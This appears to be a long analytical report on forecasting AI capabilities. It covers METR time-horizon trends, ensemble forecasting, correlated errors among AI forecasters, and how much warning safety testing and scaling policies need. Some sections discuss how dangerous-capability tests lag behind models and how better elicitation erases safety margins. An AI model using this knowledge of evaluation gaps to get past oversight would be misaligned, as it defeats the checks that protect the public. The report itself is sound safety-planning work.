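The AI Futures Project's increased confidence in August 2026 looks less justified in hindsight. One of the project's authors had earlier told a reader that more data should reduce uncertainty on average but could also increase it. In August the project added two ways of estimating when AI would automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. Adding methods can correct for weaknesses in each, but neither could include what METR later learned inside Anthropic. METR dates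 the acceleration to October 2025, so it had been under way for about ten months by August 2026. The November revision mostly corrected the forecasters' view of what was already happening.

The new forecast isn't necessarily better. It depends heavily on one company's data, a guess about AI's share, and evidence that Anthropic redacted. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and acknowledged their modeling might contain errors. If no such AI exists by the end of 2027, the August forecast may prove more accurate.

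### Where the lead was longest

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by some of the same people, did surprisingly well. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is five months ahead of that scenario. METR's assessment describes October 2026, so the scenario placed that speed-up at about March 2027. The table compares this forecast with the two dated forecasts for the other domains.

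| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research 1.7-fold | About 23 months | About 18 months | About 5 months too late |
| 90% on Cybench | About 22 months | At most 14 months | At least 8 months too late |
| AI matches the best virology team | At least 5 years | At most 4 months | At least 4½ years too late |

By this measure, AI research had the longest useful lead, about a year and a half. The evidence for that lead is the weakest, because METR's estimate is uncertain and *AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than occurred on most other measures. In cyber, the lead was about 14 months, and a planner who had prepared for the earliest date in Pimpale and colleagues' interval would have been ready in the right month. Biology had no useful lead.

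The domains also differ in how useful a correct forecast of a test score would have been. In cyber, the forecasts were late, but the tests measured something close to the danger. A model that captures flags is doing part of what an intruder does, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems. It remains unclear how well models would do against harder targets, because AISI's simulated company networks have no active defenses and the model starts with access to them.

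In biology, forecasters expected the virology result years too late and then overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. Someone who made both mistakes might have estimated the overall danger for 2025 about right, but only by luck, because the errors offset each other. Correcting only one would make the estimate wrong. For example, if biologists learn to predict AI test scores but still assume that a high-scoring AI can make novices capable in the laboratory, their forecasts of danger will become too high.

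For AI research, developers can directly measure the dangerous ability, how fast their own models are improving, so they depend less on a proxy. Outsiders can rarely see those measurements. The acceleration at Anthropic had lasted about a year before METR published its estimate, so for much of that time a public forecast would have predicted something that had already begun.

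## Ensembles of forecasts and what their spread means

A forecast with an uncertain date is still useful if its range of dates is realistic. Weather forecasters get such ranges from ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that differ in starting point, model or forecaster. They regularly check whether the ranges are wide enough. AI forecasters also compare several curves, methods or experts, but they have few past cases to check their ranges against, and their forecasts often rely on the same data.

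### How weather centers build an ensemble

The European Centre's overview *Ensemble Forecasting* explains that weather forecasts go wrong because the starting data and the model are both inexact. An ensemble therefore has to vary both.

Buizza and Leutbecher describe how the Centre did this for the 51 runs they used to measure the skill horizon. One run started from the best estimate of the current weather, and the other 50 started from slightly changed versions of it. The Centre made the changes by combining patterns of error that grow especially fast with the differences among ten alternative estimates of the current weather. Each run j then calculated how the weather would develop from

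rate of change = A + P + P′ⱼ

A is the motion of the air that the model calculates directly. P is the average effect of processes too small for the model's grid, such as individual clouds. P′ⱼ is a simulated random error, different in every run. All 51 runs use the same A and P, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in either.

Using several models reduces this problem. By 2005 Canada's weather service had 16 ensemble members, eight on each of two global models, according to *Canadian ensemble forecasts*. The members also differed in how they represented small-scale processes and in the random errors the service added to the observations.

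### Checking the spread against the error

In an ideal ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member. If the members and the real weather all vary around the same center with variance σ², the average of N members will miss the real weather by

expected squared error = σ² + σ²/N

The first term comes from the real weather's distance from the center, and the second from the distance between the center and the average of the N members. With 51 members, the second term adds only 2%, so averaged over many forecasts, the squared error of the members' average should almost equal the variance among the members.

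An ensemble is underdispersed if its spread is smaller than the actual errors. If the typical error is twice the spread, a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time will contain it only about 67% of the time. Baker, a meteorologist at the University of Reading, suggests adding some model error to widen such an ensemble. In a detailed forecast for the southern UK, Baker's team did this by randomly changing individual model settings across 23 runs.

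*How consistently do ensemble prediction systems represent the growth of atmospheric uncertainty?* (Wood, Gray and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of eight ensembles that forecast the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level. During the first four days, spread and typical error were usually within 10 meters of each other. Part of such a match can come from tuning, because forecasters can adjust the changes they make to the starting conditions until the spread is right.

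Wood and colleagues compared 12 ensembles. Outside the tropics, the ensembles agreed well on how fast uncertainty grows from day 2 to somewhere between days 4 and 8, but agreed less at shorter and longer lead times. Agreement alone doesn't prove that the ensembles are right, because they use similar models and many of the same observations and could all have the same error. The evidence against a large shared error comes from comparing spread with actual errors over many forecasts.

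### Four curves through METR's data

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, applies several models to METR's time horizon data, up to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Unlike METR, the reanalysis estimates the horizons and their trend together in a Bayesian model, which produces a probability distribution for each unknown, and it allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Its author tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time:

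- **Linear.** Ability rises steadily, which means that the horizon grows exponentially. The estimated doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).
- **Quadratic.** Ability rises faster and faster.
- **Power law.** Ability can speed up or slow down, and the data favored speeding up.
- **Saturating.** Ability follows an S-curve and levels off.

All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. A METR researcher objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would probably fit the early years badly. The author then refitted them to all the data. The fits were still close, although a single smooth curve had trouble matching a visible kink in the trend. Korenblit, a data science student, fitted a line with one break, which fell in early 2024. Compared with a straight line, the broken line got 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a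 lean, not a clear win."

A curve that fits past data well can still forecast badly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, with less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential. The curve's growth stopped accelerating on June 6, 2025, the point at which an S-curve reaches half its ceiling. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had already passed that, with 4.8 hours on METR's original test and 5.3 hours on the revised one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours the month the paper came out.

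Ge and colleagues meant the curve to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to serve as a rigorous forecast. They also proposed a model in which progress in reasoning would not start to slow until June 2026. But their S-curve had an extra adjustable constant, and they measured errors in raw time instead of doublings, so the fit depended mostly on the newest few models.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of curve

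The reanalysis estimates when AI will succeed half the time at tasks of two lengths. The first is one month, apparently counted around the clock (about 720 hours) rather than as a working month (167 hours). The second is 125 years, which the AI Futures Project has associated with automated coding. The saturating curve almost never reaches either length, so only the other three curve shapes have dates. If each distribution of dates is roughly a bell curve, its standard deviation is the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92.

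| Shape | One month: average date (95% interval) | Standard deviation | 125 years: average date (95% interval) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept. 2028 (Mar. 2028 to May 2029) | 3.6 months | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct. 2033) | 7.1 months |
| Quadratic | Nov. 2027 (Mar. 2027 to Oct. 2028) | 4.8 months | Dec. 2029 (July 2028 to Mar. 2032) | 11.2 months |
| Power law | Jan. 2028 (May 2027 to Jan. 2029) | 5.1 months | June 2030 (Dec. 2028 to Jan. 2033) | 12.5 months |

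A forecaster who considers the shapes equally likely can split the total uncertainty into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the shapes + variance between their average dates

The three average dates for the one-month threshold have a mean of March 2028. The linear date is 6 months after the mean, the quadratic date 4 months before it and the power-law date 2 months before it. The variance between shapes is therefore (36 + 16 + 4)/3 ≈ 18.7. The same calculation for the 125-year threshold gives 180.

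| Variance, in months squared | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average within shapes | 20.8 | 111 |
| Between shapes | 18.7 | 180 |
| Total | 39.4 | 291 |
| Share between shapes | 47% | 62% |

The average crossing date is 27 months after the newest data for the one-month threshold and about 60 months after it for the 125-year threshold. From the first threshold to the second, uncertainty within the shapes grows about fivefold and uncertainty between them grows almost tenfold.

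Hawkins and Sutton found something similar in climate projections, where disagreement among models matters more than natural fluctuations after the first years. In both cases the models agree fairly well over the period with data, but small differences in their responses or curvature add up as the projections extend further ahead. Better measurements of today's AI systems would mainly reduce the uncertainty within each curve shape. To reduce the rest, forecasters would need a theory that identifies the right shape, or enough time for the curves to separate.

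The disagreement is almost entirely about whether ability is accelerating. Without the linear shape, differences between shapes would account for only 4% of the spread at the one-month threshold and 6% at the 125-year threshold. The choice of shapes is therefore a large assumption. Two thresholds are also too few to show how this share changes with lead time.

Choosing a single shape can make a forecast's spread far too narrow. If the three shapes are equally likely, the linear shape's 95% interval has only about a 50% chance of containing the one-month date and a 39% chance of containing the 125-year date.

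The combined range is probably also too narrow. The saturating curve fits the past about as well as the others, and giving it any weight adds a chance that AI never reaches the threshold, which a standard deviation in months cannot express. The author also warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human working times as exact.

The forecast dates also depend on how success is defined. The date for reaching 80% reliability on month-long tasks is 11 to 20 months later, depending on the shape of the curve, if reliability means the chance of completing a random task of that length rather than one of average difficulty. METR staff disputed how large the difference between these definitions should be.

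A year after the reanalysis, it is still unclear which shape is right. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every 4.3 months from there would give about 37 hours a year later, close to the best models' roughly 40 hours, which fits the linear shape. But METR's latest doubling time is shorter, at 3.6 months, and METR has changed its tasks, which makes both comparisons uncertain.

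### Testing curves on later results

In April 2026, Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted results later than the data they were fitted to. It used four measures of capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code.

Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data and used it to predict all the later results, then repeated this with one more result added to the early part each time. The main score was the typical error on results up to six months ahead, a limit Epoch AI chose in advance. To check whether a win was luck, it repeated the comparison with some of the data left out. A curve counted among the best if it beat the overall winner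 in at least 5% of these trials.

Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. Across them, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, though the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

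This is better evidence of acceleration than a good fit to past data, but it does not establish which curve future progress will follow. Several accelerating curves predicted about equally well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. The winning pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to treat reasoning models separately.

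Six months is also too short for most of these curves to separate. Suppose one forecast has the Epoch index rising by 14 points a year, while another starts at the same rate but has that rate increase by 3 points a year every year. After six months they differ by 0.4 points, far less than ordinary fluctuations of about 2 points. After four years they differ by 24. Because the gap grows with the square of lead time, a test at six months gives very little evidence about which curve to trust at four years.

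### Combining forecasters

People and AI models can also be members of an ensemble. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than a typical participant's. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 12 AI models together matched a tournament of about 900 people.

The benefit of averaging follows from an exact identity. If p̄ is the average of several forecast probabilities p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, then

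(p̄ − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − p̄)²

The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree. Suppose three of them give an event probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, and it happens. Their average squared error is 0.387 and their disagreement is 0.027, so the squared error of the averaged forecast is the difference, 0.360. For a given level of individual accuracy, more disagreement makes the averaged forecast more accurate.

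Aitchison and colleagues tested combinations of forecasts from five AI models on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. Each combination had five forecasts, with at most three from any one model, and they tried all 101 possibilities. The best combination used four different models. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy by itself, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that one could largely replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so the measured gains are probably too high.

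*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 settled questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, since an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. But a human crowd's squared error on these questions was about half the models', so the models probably shared many avoidable mistakes too.

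If k equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.77, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.3 independent ones.

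High correlation also makes the forecasters' agreement misleading. Suppose ten forecasts of a date are each typically wrong by 6 months, and their errors have a correlation of 0.77. The forecasts will typically differ from their average by only 2.9 months, but the average itself will typically be wrong by 5.3 months. Someone who estimated the average's error from that spread, assuming independent errors, would expect it to be less than a month.

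With many members, an ensemble's spread matches the error of its average only when the correlation between members' errors is one half. An ideal weather ensemble has this correlation, where every member's error includes the same real outcome. Above one half, the ensemble is underdispersed, meaning its spread is smaller than the error of its average, and adding more members of the same kind does not fix this.

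### When better models forecast worse

Using only the most capable AI models may make a shared error worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested up to 30 models on quantities that grow faster than linearly and may suddenly stop growing or fall. It used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to score the range of outcomes the models gave.

In one experiment, the models saw 60 steps of a simulated epidemic's rise and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. Public-health measures then made cases fall. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the series grew linearly before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. The combination of faster-than-linear growth and a break in the trend therefore caused the more capable models to forecast worse.

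More capable models were better at forecasting 1,339 seasonal measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962 at two weeks (+0.64) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41). The researchers had not selected the outbreaks for their severity. Capable models detected the growth and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, but hardly moved the bottom. The outbreak usually ended well below the top, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalized the excess. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about a computer strategy game, so a test with only such questions would have missed the failure.

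Context about what the numbers meant did not reliably help. Naming the country and start date fixed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. In a forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

None of these series measured AI capabilities, and Merrill and colleagues chose several of them because they contained a break. But METR's time horizon grows exponentially and its trend could break, so an AI model asked to forecast it in hours might make the same mistake. Asking for the number of doublings instead might help, because the past trend would then be nearly linear. People forecasting AI have mostly made the opposite error, by assuming that progress would return to its old pace. If both habits persist,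 combining forecasts from people and models might be more accurate than using either alone.

### More independent members

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more confidence when several independent trends converge. This is sound advice, but trends in AI are rarely independent. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed acceleration, but those three cover many of the same AI models and focus on mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML V2, was the most unusual and showed no acceleration.

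Analyses that use the same tasks can agree closely and still all be wrong because of a few of those tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) tried eleven alternative ways of fitting success rates to task length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% time horizons within a factor of about 1.5 of each other, but METR's 95% interval, which it gets by randomly resampling the tasks, spans a factor of more than 12. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7.

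Forecasters who rely on the same measurement can all be wrong in the same direction. The November forecasts by Lifland and five colleagues rest largely on METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic. If that estimate is too high, all six forecasts are probably too early. The six forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than six separate measurements would.

A more independent ensemble would include tasks that another organization wrote and timed, and forecasts based on quantities such as training compute or companies' internal productivity. *BRIDGE* (2026), a partial example, estimates the difficulty of tasks from AI results on several benchmarks, then converts difficulty into human working time. Its doubling time is about six months, compared with 4.3 months in the reanalysis of METR's data. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours)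 after about 30 months on the slower trend and 21 on the faster one.

Forecasters can also divide up the evidence. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasters, giving each agent different evidence prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. Discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

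Even very different forecasts in an ensemble can miss the same discovery, as most forecasters missed the effect of reasoning models. Weather forecasters correct for shared misses by widening the range until it matches past errors. In Farmer and Lafond's test, for example, squared errors were about twice as large as expected, which would justify ranges about 1.4 times as wide. AI forecasts may need a larger correction, but estimating it would take many more scored forecasts at each lead time than anyone has so far.

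## How much warning safety measures need

A forecast with a wide range of dates can still come early enough if the response to it is quick. For a developer that tests its models at regular intervals,

needed lead = time between tests + time to prepare safeguards

The needed lead includes the whole interval between tests because a model could reach the alarm level the day after a test, and nobody would know until the next one. The available lead is the time capability takes to grow from the alarm level to the dangerous level. Safeguards will be ready in time if the available lead is at least as long as the needed lead.

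With three months between tests and six months of preparation, the needed lead is nine months. For a measure that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, this determines how far below the danger threshold the alarm must sound:

margin = 2^(needed lead / doubling time)

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about 5.7-fold in nine months, so nine months' warning has to come when the horizon is less than a fifth of the dangerous level. At the 7-month doubling time METR estimated in March 2025, the horizon would grow only about 2.4-fold over the same period.

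| Time between tests | Preparation | Needed lead | Margin, doubling every 3.6 months | Margin, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 10 | 3.3 |

If a developer chose the 2.4-fold margin and progress then followed the faster pace, the margin would last only 4.6 months and the safeguards would be more than four months late. Measurement error can be just as harmful. The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times its central estimate, so a model that seemed to have just reached the alarm level could already be close to the threshold.

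Six months of preparation is realistic, if slightly optimistic. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for stronger protections against theft and weapons-related misuse. It already had some of the security measures in place, and it activated the protections seven months later. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that would match everything participants in its bug bounties could find. It finished in October, seven and a half months after starting and almost three months ahead of schedule. An alarm might have made the company work faster, but some of this work was research, which is hard to rush.

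Few forecasting methods give nine months of warning. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method gave 10 or 11 months on two of its four tasks and about half that on the other two. Howe's alarm, which operates during training, would give at most about nine days in a 60-day run.

A developer can sometimes prevent harm even with little warning. If the danger comes only from outside users, the developer can keep the finished model private until the safeguards are ready, so the late warning only delays the release. This doesn't work if someone steals the model, if the danger comes from the developer's own use of it, or if a rival releases a similar one.

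### What current rules require

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required the company to test its models at least every three months and keep a safety buffer of six times effective compute. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

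In an example in Anthropic's current policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last 9.8 months. After a three-month wait for the next test, almost seven months would be left for preparation. If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would last 4.9 months, and less than two months would be left after the same wait.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months because the shorter one led to rushed testing. Anthropic (2026) reports in its record of policy changes that it had completed one round of tests three days late. The company also gave up the sixfold buffer because its methods could not predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. It saw little risk in this while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

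Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no fixed buffer. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. Just before a new report, the previous one could describe the models of seven months ago, long enough for METR's time horizon to grow almost fourfold. To narrow this gap, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These deadlines are for disclosure, and they depend on Anthropic noticing the change in time.

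Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, comes closest to the calculation above. The company sets an "alert threshold" on its early-warning tests to flag when a model could reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the threshold. This works only if it can estimate how much capability could grow between tests, and it would need a further margin to allow time to prepare safeguards.

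The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model at the "High" level to have adequate safeguards before release. This depends less on prediction, because OpenAI can delay the release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. Testing the finished model would be too late, so OpenAI must either forecast that level or detect it during training.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which requires much less predictability than a fixed date would. But a range of almost eight years, like the one Pimpale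 and colleagues gave for RE-Bench, would help little in scheduling safeguards.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has already used a forecast to decide that it has met a threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research covers a doubling of the pace of progress that the company can "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it considered this threshold met because of its overall pace and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

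Expectations are included because measurements of the pace come late. Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. As Zinner notes, Anthropic acknowledged in a November 2 filing that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

A threshold based on a forecast can give earlier warning but is harder for outsiders to check. The filing includes no dates, future model names or figure for the expected acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the forecasts that METR saw. There is also little agreement about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. METR thought they plausibly had, but Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

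### How tests fall behind capability

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how testing can fail even when evaluators run tests regularly. The model places every danger on a single scale. Evaluators estimate the danger level of the best AI system as the highest level that any of their tests detects. The model assumes that a test can miss an ability but never reports one that is absent, so the estimate can't exceed the true level.

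How good the tests are at each level is their sensitivity, k. If k is the same at all levels, the probability that the tests detect nothing above a level y is

exp(−k(Y − y))

Suppose Y has risen one unit above a danger threshold. The chance that the tests have missed the crossing is 14% for stronger tests (k = 2) and 61% for weaker ones (k = 0.5). Once Y is well above zero, the estimate of Y is too low by 1/k on average, which is half a unit for the stronger tests and two units for the weaker ones.

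Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and danger that rises by one unit per period. In some of their cases, the evaluators have almost no tests for dangers above level 6, where k falls to 0.1.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Under 0.01% | 0.5 periods |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 periods |
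| Strong up to level 6 | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weak up to level 6 | 41% | 1.3 periods |

The delay in the last row is shorter than the one in the second row only because it excludes the 41% of crossings that nobody ever detects. A record of how quickly evaluators found past dangers would have the same bias.

The numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that k would be hard to estimate for real tests. The model is more useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget. In one simulation, developers spend heavily on new tests at first, then cut back under competitive pressure. The estimates stay accurate for a while because the early tests cover the next few levels of danger, which would give evaluators false confidence. Then the error grows quickly just past the threshold, and the evaluators have very little chance of detecting the crossing.

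Spending the whole budget on one kind of test also works badly. If evaluators test only for dangers slightly above the current estimate, which is already too low, their errors accumulate. If they test only at the threshold, they can't see capability approaching it, and might cut spending or allow faster progress because the danger doesn't seem to be growing. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between the two. They also find that starting late is expensive, because evaluators must then build more tests in less time and have less data on how fast the danger is growing. A good forecast would make testing cheaper, because evaluators would know the next level of danger and could concentrate their tests there.

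Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, adds real cost data from METR's time horizon study, in which a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. Bova simulated AI systems at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030, with time horizons that doubled about every seven months. A complete test covered tasks ranging from those a system would pass 90% of the time to those it would pass 10% of the time. When money was short, the evaluators dropped the hardest tasks.

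If costs rise in this way, tasks more than half as long as the longest one account for about half the cost of a complete test, so halving the budget removes the tasks that would reveal the newest abilities. The budget for a complete test must also double whenever the horizon does. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the budget would have to grow about tenfold a year at constant prices.

Bova compared two ways of detecting when a system reached a time horizon of about 290 hours. The first was a score that gave harder tasks more weight, similar to ordinary benchmark scoring. With a tight budget, it detected the change late and often didn't detect it at all during the period. The second, METR's method of fitting an S-curve to success rates, worked well even after large budget cuts.

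This is a good reason to record how difficult each task is, but the S-curve did well partly because the simulated AI systems followed an S-curve and all had the same slope. The slopes of real systems vary considerably. METR was already using the S-curve when a shortage of hard tasks left it with such a wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

### When a weak forecast justifies action

Deciding whether to act on a forecast requires knowing the costs of acting and of not acting. Meteorologists have a simple rule for this, the cost-loss rule. Suppose protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which otherwise occurs with probability p. Someone who protects pays C. Someone who doesn't should expect to lose pL. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

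p > C/L

A farmer who can protect a $100,000 crop from frost for $2,000 should do so whenever the chance of a killing frost is above 2%.

Suppose that delaying a new AI model and adding safeguards costs $100 million and prevents a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage. The developer should take these measures when the probability of an attack is above 1%. Suppose also that 0.5% of new models would lead to such an attack. A well-calibrated forecaster gives one model in ten a 2% probability of leading to an attack and the rest 0.33%. The forecaster's Brier skill score relative to the base rate is only 0.005.

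| Policy | Average cost per model |
|---|---|
| Always protect | $100 million |
| Never protect | $50 million |
| Protect when the forecast is 2% | $40 million |
| Protect with perfect foresight | $0.5 million |

Without a forecast, the best policy is never to protect, because the 0.5% chance of a loss is below the 1% break-even point. Following the forecast means spending $100 million to protect one model in ten. Averaged over all models, that is $10 million for protection plus $30 million in expected losses from the unprotected ones. Even a forecast with almost no skill therefore cuts the expected cost by a fifth, from $50 million to $40 million per model.

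If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, the developer should act at any probability above 0.1%. Even the lower forecast exceeds that, so the developer should always protect, and the forecast makes no difference. A forecast is useful only if it sometimes falls above C/L and sometimes below. For the largest harms, the base rate alone may justify protection, if someone can estimate it.

In this example, 49 out of 50 alarms would be false, and people who pay $100 million each time and see nothing happen may stop responding. If they ignored half the alarms, the forecast would save $5 million per model instead of $10 million, and they might come to distrust better forecasts too. Publishing the probability would help, because a 2% forecast isn't wrong when nothing happens. Knowing an alarm's error rates in advance would also help, though when the danger is rare, even an alarm as reliable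 as Howe's could be false most of the times it goes off.

Safety measures also hinder people who pose no threat. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many were false positives. Anthropic kept blocks in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can help or harm.

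Competition can also weaken the case for protection, because L includes only the loss that the protection would prevent. If attackers could still do half the damage with a rival's model, L in the original example would fall to $5 billion and C/L would rise to 2%, so the alarm would barely justify acting. Anthropic gives a similar reason for dropping its promise to meet its strictest safety standards whatever other companies do. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

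A developer can also add protection in stages, with a different threshold for each. If building a filter costs $5 million and having it ready would prevent the $10 billion loss, building it is worthwhile once the probability of that loss reaches 0.05%. Turning the filter on for all users costs much more, so the developer can wait for stronger evidence before doing that.

### Forecasts, frequent tests or early preparation

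Supporters of relying on forecasts can argue that only forecasts give enough time to build safeguards that take a year or more, but past errors have been about as long as the lead needed. The forecast for Cybench predicted a date at least eight months too late, which would have used up most of a nine-month lead, although the early end of its range was about right. When late safeguards would be much worse than early ones, it is therefore better to plan for the early end of a range than for the median.

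Frequent tests with wide margins don't require forecasting when a dangerous ability will appear, but they do require a precursor to appear well before it. Testing more often helps if the gap between the two is small, but not if they appear together, which Barnett and Thiergart consider possible.

Better elicitation can also use up a margin without any new training. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. If evaluators had treated the 5% as evidence of a wide margin, most of that margin would have disappeared as soon as someone published the better set-up.

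In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that Anthropic's biology tests would catch a step change in advance. Passing a test shows that the current model is below the threshold, but an early warning also requires knowing how large the next step could be. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, and a similar jump would cut a nine-month lead to two months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its misalignment assessment.

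The remaining option is to prepare safeguards without waiting for a warning. OpenAI did this in late 2025 when it planned as though each new model could reach its "High" level for cyberattack. If the safeguards already exist, developers need only as much lead as the time between tests. With three months between tests and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the margin falls from 5.7-fold to 1.8-fold, and a forecast error of several months does much less damage. This approach is probably best for dangers that developers already understand, such as help with known biological weapons, because the same filters and security measures will be useful whenever the danger arrives.

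Keeping a safeguard in reserve works less well when nobody knows how to build it. Anthropic's plans for automated AI research include ambitious security projects to protect against the world's best-resourced attackers, and the company can't have finished versions of these waiting. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* takes a stricter position for such cases, arguing that developers should have to justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that the gap between precursor and dangerous capabilities is wide enough, and should stop development if they can't. Since they also think no one can currently justify that assumption, applying their rule strictly would halt frontier development now.

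Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development enough to proceed safely, but rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The proposals include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Slower progress would give more warning even if forecasting did not improve. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to 7, a 5.7-fold margin would last 17.5 months instead of nine. Evaluators inside a company could also test more often, and would see results that outsiders now learn about months later.

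Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up. The pause gives the company more time to prepare for misuse by customers. It does much less to reduce the danger from automated AI research, because the company can still use unreleased models to build their successors.
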